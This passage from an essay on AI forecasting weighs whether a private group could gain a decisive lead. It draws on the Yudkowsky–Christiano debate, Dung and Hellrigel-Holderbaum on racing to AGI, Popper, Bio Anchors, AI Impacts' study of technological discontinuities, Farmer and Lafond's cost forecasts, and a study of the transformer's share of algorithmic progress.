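Yudkowsky's main reply was that one system can contain nearly all the technology of another and have almost none of its effect. His clearest example was again the nuclear pile. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, a million neutrons will dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations, but if each leads to 1.001, they will grow to about 22 billion. If AI that improves AI has a similar threshold, the version from a month earlier would be a poor basis for predicting what came next.

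He also gave examples from business. No earlier digital currency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions, and no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. These examples are weaker because customers in such markets tend to gather around one winner, so a small advantage can bring an enormous reward. Amazon's success doesn't mean that its competitors were years behind in technology.

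Yudkowsky also doubted that the weaker versions would make much money. Regulators might take years to approve self-driving cars or new vaccines, even if AI could design them quickly, so the profits that are supposed to attract rivals might not appear in time. Christiano thought some countries might block such uses, but probably not all of them. He named factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips as things AI could help make.

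Christiano applied the same argument to self-improvement. If a system could improve itself explosively within a day, he said, an earlier system could have done it within a month, and would have got there first. This is persuasive if the speed of self-improvement rises smoothly from one generation of systems to the next. But the nuclear example is still an objection, because a pile just below the critical threshold never sustains a chain reaction.

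Events since then don't clearly favour either Christiano or Yudkowsky. Investment in AI has grown to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much as Christiano expected. He also expected competition to wear down the tenfold markup he thought Nvidia charged on its chips, but Nvidia went on to become the most valuable company in the world, so heavy spending by rivals doesn't always close a gap. Christiano gave AI less than a 4% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level scores within days of each other in July 2025, so the ability came sooner than Christiano expected, but neither company was alone in having it.

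### A promising rival can borrow

James Miller made the argument about capital markets in a comment on a post that Carl Shulman published on the same day as *Billion Dollar Bots*. Shulman had argued that the first firm with a cost-effective emulation would get a vastly higher return on its research spending than anyone else. Miller imagined firm A, which has such an emulation, and firm B, which would need a lot of time and money to develop one. He argued that if each firm were given a dollar, A would earn more with it.

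But if investors expect B to make a long-term economic profit, meaning more than its resources could earn in their best other use, then "it could raise all the money it wanted on capital markets". Firm A's higher earnings would give it no funding advantage. A billionaire's savings would give no such advantage either, as long as rivals had a plan that investors believed in. Yudkowsky made a compatible remark elsewhere in the debate: "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." "Foom" was the participants' word for an AI's sudden rise in capability.

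Shulman's warning that creditors might be unable to enforce their loans was his reply to Miller. B would also have to approach lenders without prompting a government to seize the technology. Shulman expected governments to do exactly that, under national security laws, once they learned that a private firm had cheap emulations. He thought it absurd to suppose they would leave the firm alone. (Hanson objected to Shulman's reasoning on other grounds, to do with opportunity cost.)

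For that reason, Shulman described ways a firm could raise money without attracting attention. Its emulations, running much faster than people, could produce music, books and computer games for an existing company to sell online without saying who made them. Or the firm could secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who had server farms, and offer them almost anything in exchange for computing time.

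Private wealth matters more than Miller thought if Shulman is right about lenders, although the owner could still lose the technology if Shulman is right about governments. Miller's argument also assumes that B has something to gain by coming second and that money can buy what B lacks, but neither is certain. Investors would be foolish to back a firm whose market will be gone before it has a product, and a loan won't help much if chip makers have sold out for the next two years.

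### Why a large lead may be hard to get

The most recent version of the sceptical case is about countries, but much of it applies to companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a nation would gain less than people think from being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking.

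Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. People who favour racing seem to imagine a level that gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over anyone even one level lower. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the owner might need a much bigger gap, such as being at level 30 when rivals are at level 15. They also mention the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which better software can't quickly supply while robotics advances slowly. A private owner would find it even harder than a state to get weapons in those numbers.

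Three things would make a 15-level gap hard to open:

- **Catching up is easier than leading.** Each further gain from more compute and data may cost more than the last. Followers can also use distillation, training their own models on the leader's outputs. Tomasik made a similar point about business, where a company that is behind knows what to aim for and can take apart the leader's product.
- **Theft.** One well-known framework ranks cybersecurity from level 1 to level 5, where level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and could not reach 4 or 5 within a few months.
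- **Sabotage.** A state that feared permanent inferiority might damage a rival's data centres, or even fire missiles at them.

A fund that sold no product would be safe from distillation, because outsiders would never see its model's outputs. But it would be vulnerable to theft, because it would have to defend itself against foreign intelligence services with a private company's resources, and its best protection would be going unnoticed.

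Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't treat any of this as conclusive. AI might help companies defend their systems, and nobody yet knows whether it will help attackers more. Better algorithms might also escape the diminishing returns to compute and data if each system can design a more efficient way to train the next, which could turn a small lead into a huge one. They reply that very rapid development makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no human has the advantage. That is a good reason for an owner to fear getting ahead, but it doesn't show that the technical gap would stay small.

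They illustrate their conclusion with a game between two countries, using scores meant only to rank the outcomes. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races, so racing is always the better choice. They then lower the score for both racing to 1, to allow for the dangers of a race, and the score for racing alone to 3, to allow for doubts about a decisive lead. A country whose rival holds back now gains nothing by racing. But it still does better by racing if its rival races, so the argument also depends on their claim that restraint by one side makes the other less likely to race.

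### If one insight were worth years of progress

Some of these arguments would fail if a private group discovered a single very powerful method. Suppose the method made training 400 times as efficient, which equals two years of progress at 20-fold annual growth. Hanson's argument would fail outright, because the group would have gained in one step what would otherwise take about 600 improvements of 1%. The assumption that capability rises one modest level at a time would also fail.

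Sandberg's argument would fail if the method let an AI learn specialities such as chips, data and security for itself, as Byrnes expects of brain-like AI. If the method only made training cheaper, the group would still need experts in those fields. Christiano's argument would fail if the method did nothing useful until it was complete. If a half-finished version gave a 20-fold gain, it would be very profitable, and somebody would probably be selling it already.

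The risk of theft would increase, because a short description of the method might be as useful to a spy as the trained model.

Miller's argument might hold up better than the others, depending on how much the group had spent. A rival using the old methods would need 400 times as much hardware to match the group. If the group had used $100 million of hardware, the rival would need $40 billion, which several companies could raise. At $10 billion, the rival would need $4 trillion, which no lender could supply. Richer rivals could therefore match a small group by buying more hardware, even if they never learned its secret, while a company that was already a giant would be much safer. Miller's argument works only if the old methods can do the job with enough hardware, which Byrnes denies.

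## The argument that progress is too discontinuous to predict

People who expect a private group to jump ahead and people who doubt it both think they can say roughly how AI will progress. Others think nobody can. Their argument goes like this:

1. The advances that matter most are discontinuities, meaning sudden advances worth many years of progress at the earlier rate.
2. Nobody can foresee a discontinuity.
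3. So nobody can say anything useful about whether or when someone will jump ahead.

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) takes a similar view of AI in general. He points out that when printing was new, nobody foresaw what it would lead to. He thinks people can predict the short-term results of such technologies, imperfectly, but not the medium-term ones. He therefore favors "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. Cowen was writing about whether AI might wipe out humanity, but the same reasoning would apply to predictions that a private firm will leave everyone else behind.

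Both premises are partly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. An event can be sudden and still have known odds, and someone who doesn't know whether a jump is coming has no reason to assume it isn't.

### Popper on knowledge that doesn't exist yet

The best support for the second premise comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, whom Cowen mentions in passing. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked theories such as Marxism that claim to find laws of history and use them to predict the future. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. He concluded that there can be no science of history that works like theoretical physics.

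The argument depends mostly on its claim about scientific knowledge. Popper thought it obvious that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was growing and resources were limited. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food. For AI, the argument would be that anyone who could describe in working detail the method that will put somebody years ahead in 2032 would already have the method, so the discovery would have happened now and not in 2032.

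Popper admitted that this argument was not a logical proof. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he published one in 1982 that tries to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a machine that worked out next year's result today would already have produced it.

However, Popper immediately limited his argument, accepting that economists, for example, can predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought most predictions in natural science also say that if X happens, then Y will. Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally because the solar system, unlike a society, is isolated and keeps repeating itself.

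A calculation of how long a lead would last is also conditional. If a group gains a 400-fold advantage and its rivals' effective compute grows 20-fold a year, the rivals will need two years to reach the group's present position. Popper's argument doesn't rule out conditional statements like this. But he also distinguished laws from trends, and would have called the 20-fold growth a trend. Trends can stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change, so the two-year figure holds only if the growth continues at that rate.

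Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes a more basic objection. Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later and don't know now, so it is true by definition that nobody has it yet. That doesn't prove that any particular discovery is coming or will be important, and it doesn't stop anyone from knowing some things about the future. In the early twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. Similarly, someone might reasonably predict a much more efficient way to train AI without knowing what it is.

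Even so, Popper's argument is a good reason to distrust detailed stories about who will find which method. McDonough adds that a prediction can lead people to act in ways that make it false. Capitalists, for example, could read Marx's account of how capitalism would collapse and change their practices. Similarly, if a forecast convinced people that one firm was about to jump ahead, the firm's rivals and the government would have time to respond.

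### Why hardware trends don't give a date

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more practical case against predicting dates. He thinks it is safe to predict that somebody will eventually build human-level AI, because human brains show that the problem has a solution and researchers keep making progress on it. But he thinks getting the date right is almost impossible until about two years beforehand. People foresaw aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945.

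His main early example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a human brain performs about 10^13 operations a second and that supercomputers would do the same by about 2010, when he expected human-level AI. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but there was still no human-level AI. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano objected that Moravec seemed to have meant some time between 2010 and 2030, which would make the prediction much better than it sounds.

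Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available
- how much people know about making AI
- how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge.

The first follows a steady trend on a graph, but nobody knows how to graph the other two. He illustrates the problem with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to predict when the Earth would end, because nobody knows the current minimum.

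A private group that found a much better method would need less computing power than everyone else, so people who watched only chip sales and data centres would notice nothing unusual. Popper's proof doesn't rule this out, because it is about predicting one's own future results, and one group may already know what everyone else will learn in two years. Yudkowsky calls such knowledge a "Thielian secret", after the investor Peter Thiel. He advises people who don't have one to plan on two years' warning at most.

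What a fortune can buy also depends on the methods available at the time. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to predict what its customers would like. Yudkowsky recalls that the winning entry in 2007 averaged the results of 107 models, because nobody then had a standard way to get better answers by putting far more computing power into one model. A billionaire with a hundred times as much hardware as the other contestants would have gained little from it. Moravec could not have known in 1988 that deep learning, which trains very large neural networks on huge amounts of data, would later make hardware much more valuable.

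Yudkowsky probably goes too far, because some parts of AI progress have been fairly predictable. Carl Shulman replied that forecasts based on compute, labour and time do relatively well by the standards of technology forecasting. Shulman thought compute deserved the most attention, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude while human labour had grown by only a few.

Christiano gave figures from chess that support both sides. A programmer with modern algorithms could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the winner's computing. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. By that measure, hardware contributed much more than algorithms. But more hardware could not practically have brought the old algorithms to a 2015 level of play. Hardware trends are therefore a good guide to how cheaply people will do what they can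 already do, but a worse guide to when they will do something new, as a group that jumped ahead would.

### Smooth growth at the wrong rate

Progress can be discontinuous and still be predictable on average. A radioactive atom decays all at once, at a moment nobody can predict, but physicists can predict very accurately how many of the atoms in a gram of material will decay this year. Advances in AI could be equally sudden and still arrive at a steady average rate. Smooth growth, meanwhile, can surprise people who have misjudged its rate.

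A well-known forecast went wrong in this second way. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a report for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, on when AI would transform the world. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* summarises the forecast as a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The report estimated how much effective compute such an AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how fast the available amount was growing. The formula for the length of a lead also gives the time needed to reach that amount if we replace the leader's advantage with N, the factor by which effective compute still has to grow.

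Several years later, Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared the model's assumptions with what had happened. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated the model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. They were nearly right about spending and the price of chips, but they expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%.

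That one error changes the date a lot. Take N as a trillion, which is about the distance Alexander describes between the AI of 2020 and human-level AI:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillion-fold | Starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 21.6 | about 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 11.7 | about 2032 |

The full model is more complicated but gives similar answers. Davidson's version gave 2043, and with the corrected figures it gives 2030. A mistake about how much compute the AI needs would matter less. If it needed a thousand times more, reaching that amount would take only three more years at 10.7-fold annual growth.

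Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She guessed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. Later research found that apparent progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and improving the frontier is a hard task.

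A forecast can be off by ten years or more without any discontinuity. Alexander thinks that by February 2026 AI methods had not changed as radically as Yudkowsky expected. In 2021 Yudkowsky also suspected that scaling up GPT models would stop working at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Developers have since gone far past GPT-4, partly through scale and partly, since 2024, by letting models use more computing power while working on each answer.

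But Yudkowsky also had an either/or argument for expecting AI before 2050, and it has held up better. Either current methods would succeed sooner than Cotra thought, or researchers would find better ones in the meantime. He didn't need to know which, because a forecaster can sometimes predict a result without predicting how it will come about, as long as several routes lead to it.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Yudkowsky was right about the method. It says the hard part was estimating how much compute human-level AI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Alexander's account seems more convincing, because correcting the growth rate removes most of the error. But nobody can confirm how much compute human-level AI requires until someone has built it.

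### Not knowing applies to both sides

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's change of mind shows how people can go wrong when they treat not knowing when AI will arrive as a reason not to expect it soon. In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, he said he was so unsure when superhuman AI would arrive that his "uncertainty was in the exponent". For all he knew, it could take thousands of years. By December 2023, he thought he had been wrong not to take the next decade or so more seriously.

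If Aaronson had applied this uncertainty consistently, he would have expected AI sooner. Suppose he had thought superhuman AI was equally likely to take 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000. Then he should have put the chance of it arriving at 25% by 2019 and 50% by 2109, with only a 25% chance that it would take thousands of years.

In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson says he still knows of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened. His mistake was to demand proof from people who expected dramatic change but not from people who expected none. He now thinks nobody should use radical ignorance as an excuse to guess, in practice, that everything will stay basically the same.

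If nobody can foresee large advances, then nobody can be confident that a particular fund will be well ahead of Google by 2030, or rule out that some fund will. A government that says it can't know whether a private jump will happen, and then makes no plans for one, is in effect assuming that it won't.

Aaronson also recalls an idea that shows why foresight may not be enough. In 2014 he thought someone should be able to build a vastly better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't already trying this, and assumed they had a good reason. Language models later succeeded in much this way. An outsider had a rough version of one of the decade's most valuable ideas, but he lacked the detailed method and the hardware to test it.

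In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accuses Cowen of a general mistake he calls the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", which is to conclude that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth. Not knowing what it would do would hardly be a reason to relax. Listing a hundred possible outcomes wouldn't make the bad one 1% likely either, because people can divide the harmless outcomes as finely as they like.

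Past cases alone don't settle such questions, because people can choose which ones to count. Alexander notes that a hundred major inventions since farming have not wiped out humanity, which makes the risk from AI look close to zero. But he also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human-like species appeared and its predecessor died out, which makes the risk look close to 100%. People could also reach opposite conclusions about private leads in AI, depending on whether they compare AI with industries that one firm dominated or industries where rivals quickly caught up.

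*Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* reads Cowen more charitably, taking his main point to be that modern civilisation depends on an optimistic attitude to uncertainty that nobody can quantify. That could be a good reason to let people experiment with new technology, but it doesn't make it any less likely that one of them will jump ahead.

Alexander suggests giving a statement a probability of 50% if you know nothing about it. That doesn't help much here, because the answer depends on how you word the question. The statement "a private group will jump ahead by 2036" gets 50%, but if there are three possibilities, a private group, a state or nobody, each seems to deserve a third. Alexander found the same problem with lists of outcomes. To get a useful number, you have to assume something about how often jumps happen and who makes them.

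### A simple model of jumps

Suppose that the field makes an average of 0.1 large jumps a year, or one every ten years, and that one jump doesn't make the next more or less likely. Suppose also that each jump comes from a particular group with probability p, the group's share of all AI research. The group then makes an average of 0.1 × p jumps a year.

In a short period of dt years, the chance that the group makes no jump is about 1 − 0.1 × p × dt. Multiplying these chances together for every short period in ten years gives exp(−p). So over ten years:

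chance of at least one jump = 1 − exp(−p)

In the model, a small fund with 2% of the research has a 2% chance of making at least one jump. A giant company with 25% has a 22% chance, slightly less than its share because it may make two jumps and because the field may make none. The model gives these exact odds even though nobody in it can say when the next jump will come or what it will be.

The rate is invented, and the history of other technologies may suggest a better one. Here is what happens over ten years if the true rate is ten times lower or higher:

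| Who makes at least one jump | 0.01 jumps a year | 0.1 jumps a year | 1 jump a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the field | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| A group with 25% of the research | 2.5% | 22% | 92% |
| A group with 2% of the research | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

Someone who thinks the three rates equally likely should average across each row, which gives the large group a 39% chance of a jump and the small group 7%. Uncertainty about the rate therefore raises both groups' chances well above what the middle rate alone suggests. However, if jumps came every year, few would produce a long lead, because the other 75% of the field would make one every 16 months on average.

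The model also shows why discontinuity makes a surprise lead more likely. Suppose the field improves algorithmic efficiency 400-fold, equal to two years of progress at 20-fold a year, and groups keep their discoveries secret. If the improvement comes in 600 steps of 1%, a group with 2% of the research will find about 12 of them, which gives it a lead of two weeks. If it comes in a single jump, the group has a 2% chance of gaining two years and otherwise gains nothing. The average lead is still about two weeks. But when progress is lumpy, meaning that it comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones, most small groups gain nothing and an occasional one gets far ahead.

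Stories about a private fortune or a single firm jumping ahead would be much less plausible if progress were smooth, yet people sometimes cite discontinuity, the first premise, as a reason to dismiss them.

### The likeliest winner may still lose

A reader of Phil Goetz's post about Google raised a useful objection, using a lottery as an analogy. If one person holds ten of a thousand tickets and 990 other people hold one each, the person with ten is ten times as likely to win as anyone else but still has a 99% chance of losing. Similarly, Google could be the company most likely to jump ahead and still be unlikely to do it.

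In the model, a company with 25% of the research has a 16% chance of making the first large jump within ten years. There is a 47% chance that somebody else makes it and a 37% chance that nobody does. If no other group had more than 2% of the research, the company would be at least 12 times as likely as any rival to be first, but it would still be unlikely to make the first jump in that time.

The objection is a good one against predictions of who will jump ahead. It is much weaker against the claim that some private group will, and so is Cowen's remark that every specific scenario is unlikely. Even if a hundred scenarios in which different companies jump ahead are each unlikely, together they can make it likely that some company will.

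### If good ideas don't follow spending

The model so far assumes that a group with ten times the research is ten times as likely to make a jump, which might not be true. Large companies may put most of their staff on the same approach, leaving unusual ideas to outsiders. But if a new method can't be found or tested without large experiments, the biggest companies would make more of the jumps than their share of research implies.

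To see how much this matters, imagine a field with two giants, each doing 25% of the research, and 25 small groups, each doing 2%. The total rate stays at 0.1 jumps a year. These are the chances over ten years under four different rules:

| A group's chance of making each jump is proportional to | One giant | One small group | Any of the 25 small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square of its research | 37% | 0.3% | 7% |
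| Its research | 22% | 2% | 39% |
| The square root of its research | 10% | 3% | 54% |
| Nothing (every group has the same chance) | 4% | 4% | 60% |

Even under the last rule, each small group is unlikely to succeed, but the chance that at least one does rises to 60%, and nobody knows in advance which to watch. If there were hundreds of such groups, many of them unknown to the public, the giants would make hardly any of the jumps. The argument that insight could produce a private jump depends on something like the bottom rows being true. If discoveries need big experiments, as at least some have, the top row would be closer to the truth.

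Under the last rule, a fortune doesn't raise a group's chance of making a discovery, but it can affect how far ahead the discovery puts the group. If hardware is divided like research, each giant has 12.5 times as much as a small group. A small group whose jump made its training 10 times as efficient would still have less effective compute than a giant. A 400-fold jump would put it 32-fold ahead, a lead of about 14 months if effective compute grows 20-fold a year. With as much hardware as the giant, its lead would be two years. A group with a thousandth of a giant's hardware would still be behind after a 400-fold jump, unless somebody paid for more hardware.

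## How often technology has moved in jumps

The model of jumps used an invented rate of one large jump every ten years. The history of other technologies gives some idea of whether that rate is reasonable. The most relevant collection of cases is *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which AI Impacts, a small research group, began in 2015 and last substantially updated in 2020.

### Ten events in 38 trends

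The researchers collected possible examples of sudden progress from their own reading and from the public. For each one, they looked for something measured over a long period, such as the height of the tallest structure or the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day. They found 38 trends in about 21 areas.

The researchers then worked out how fast each trend had been moving and measured how many years early each new record arrived. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later it reaches 800. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They counted discontinuities above 10 years as substantial and those above 100 as large. They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand out.

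A study of 38 trends found 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced these 14, since some caused more than one. Twelve of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, of which the nuclear bomb is the most famous. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 500 years, the 11 doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken more than 5,000 years. AI Impacts puts the figure at about 7,000 years, but it found no clear sign that nuclear weapons gave more explosive power for the money.

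The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a similar case. Until 1858, a message took more than a week to cross by ship, and the cable could send 98 words in 16 hours. For a 140-character message, this gain equaled 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, though a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month, and nobody had another one working for eight years.

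These jumps were enormous on one measure and much smaller, or absent, on others. AI Impacts' breakdown suggests this is common. AI Impacts found substantial discontinuities in 13 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as size or height, but in only two of the six that came closer to tracking what people wanted the product to do, and none of those were large. Six trends are too few to prove much, but they are a reason not to read too much into a sudden rise in one AI test score.

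### What private money bought

At least four of the ten events were private ventures. Cyrus Field led all the attempts to lay a transatlantic cable, invested a lot of his own money, and started new companies when earlier ones failed. Grace suspects that his persistence made fast transatlantic messages possible years sooner. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, won a newspaper's cash prize.

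The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. By many measures, nobody built a larger one for forty years. Its owners apparently never filled its holds, and it lost money for years before they sold it. A determined private backer can produce a jump, but this one was worth little because so few people needed a ship that big.

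Some jumps came from smooth progress reaching a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster every year from 1903, but none could set an Atlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then planes were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Intercontinental missiles made a similar jump, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Grace thinks somebody watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted that jump.

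AI could have thresholds like these if a system has to be very reliable before anyone will let it do a job alone. Smooth technical progress would then produce a sudden change in what AI does. But every developer near the threshold would cross it at around the same time, so such a jump wouldn't by itself put one of them years ahead.

### How far to trust the count

AI Impacts chose its trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, and 12 of the 38 (32%) did. That share is much too high for technology in general, and the group describes its results as a loose upper bound. Nuño Sempere, working independently on the same question, looked at a wider list of 50 technologies and judged that 12 had a big discontinuity. Sempere guessed that about a third of those would turn out to be large and robust on closer study, or 4 in 50 (8%). Even that may be too high, because AI Impacts had discarded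 weak candidates before it measured anything.

The count also depends on how the researchers extended the earlier trend. If ship sizes had been growing steadily, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But British warships had been growing faster and faster, and on a curve that allows for this, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes from such cases that the default chance of a large jump is "quite low". It finds the arguments that AGI will be different unconvincing, but does not rule them out.

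The ten-year cutoff is the study's main limitation for judging private leads in AI. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none when AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular, won an image-recognition contest in 2012. But at 20-fold growth a year, ten years of progress is a factor of about ten trillion. A developer that gained two years on everyone else would be far ahead, yet AI Impacts would not have counted that jump. The study therefore shows that jumps on the scale of the nuclear bomb are rare, but it provides very little evidence about how often two-year jumps happen.

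### Why costs are easier to forecast than inventions

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond tested how well simple trends predict costs. They collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, most of them industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 that had clearly been getting cheaper. For a series of past dates, they forecast later costs from the five yearly changes before each date and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

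Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, then:

y next year = y this year + μ + n

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock that averages zero and has a standard deviation of K. The shocks add up, so if progress stalls for a year, the model's forecast is that it will continue at its usual rate from the level it has reached, without catching up later.

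To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond multiply the average change over the past m years by τ. This goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, which adds K²τ to the expected squared error. The estimate of the drift is also slightly off, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year, which adds K²τ²/m. Leaving out a correction for having to estimate K, the total is:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

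The square root of this gives the typical size of an error, shown here as a multiple of K:

| Years ahead | Using 5 past changes | Using 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

At first the typical error grows with the square root of time. Over periods much longer than the record of past data, it grows almost in proportion to time.

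The real errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model fitted well. They used it to forecast the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 a watt in 2013 and had been falling by about 10% a year. Their figures imply a central forecast of about $0.15 for 2030, with a 95% range from $0.02 to $1.18. They put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 at about 5%.

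That is a wide range, but it is a real forecast, and nobody could make one like it for a particular invention. A cost trend combines many small changes in materials, factories and designs, so most of the surprises cancel out. That doesn't happen with a single invention, which also has no record to extend, because a price series starts only once the product exists. Trends do break, and Farmer and Lafond didn't model the breaks separately, but the past forecast errors they used include them.

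Farmer and Lafond excluded technologies that weren't clearly improving, such as nuclear power, so their results don't show whether a new technology will improve at all. Among the technologies they kept, those that improved fastest were also the most erratic. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by about 57% in a typical year, but an ordinary shock could multiply or divide the resulting cost by 2.3. AI is improving even faster, so a realistic forecast of its progress would probably have very wide error bars.

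If costs fall because people make more of a product, rather than because time passes, a rich buyer could speed up progress by ordering more. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on total production so far. When one kind missed, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so forecasting records alone don't show whether time or production lowers costs.

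### Two changes behind most of AI's algorithmic gains

Cost trends describe a whole industry. For private leads in AI, it matters more how lumpy progress in algorithms has been.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 survey by Grace that compared how much better algorithms and better hardware had contributed to progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem. Algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware. Their gains formed a fairly smooth curve over several years, which suggests small steps rather than jumps.

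*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that progress in language models was more uneven. Other researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To trace the sources of that gain, the paper's team trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much extra compute the models needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements were worth less than 2-fold. Multiplying the separate gains together gives 21.7-fold, but the improvements overlapped, and in combination they gave only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for factors the team couldn't test, such as better data, the total for small models stayed below 100-fold.

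The team found most of the missing gain only when they looked at scale. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the older neural networks that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend, the team estimated that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels.

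The other big change was how developers divided their compute between making a model larger and training it on more data. An influential 2020 paper recommended too little data, and researchers corrected it in 2022. The correction made almost no difference to small models but produced a 3.7-fold gain for models at 2023 scale.

These two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The transformer alone accounts for 72%. The largest transformer the team trained had only 29 million parameters, so the estimate of a 352-fold gain from the transformer is a long extrapolation. A further 6.5-fold gain remains unexplained, and the study ends before developers began training models to reason at length. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong for the gain to have come from many equal steps.

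The results also show how a jump can look like a smooth trend. A transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with compute, so the same invention brought larger gains each year as developers used more of it. A series of ever larger modern transformers appears to gain about 63% a year in algorithmic efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but nothing from year to year when measured against a plain transformer.

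The transformer probably advanced AI by almost two years when it appeared. The compute used to train notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency, by the earlier estimate, 2.8-fold, which together make 11.6-fold. At that rate, a 77-fold gain from the transformer equals 21 months of progress. Lower estimates of the gain start at 20-fold, or 15 months. Google invented the transformer and published it.

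### What a small group would miss

A group with little hardware would gain less from a discovery like this. For models trained with only 10^16 operations, the team estimates that a decade of better algorithms may have raised efficiency about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from ten years of better chips. Developers at the frontier gained thousands of times as much efficiency from the same published ideas.

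The group might also fail to recognise what it had found. It would have noticed the transformer, which did better even in small tests, but would have greatly underestimated it. It would probably have missed the change in how to divide compute. Some methods could even do worse than existing ones on a small cluster but much better on a huge one, and only a developer with a huge cluster would discover this.

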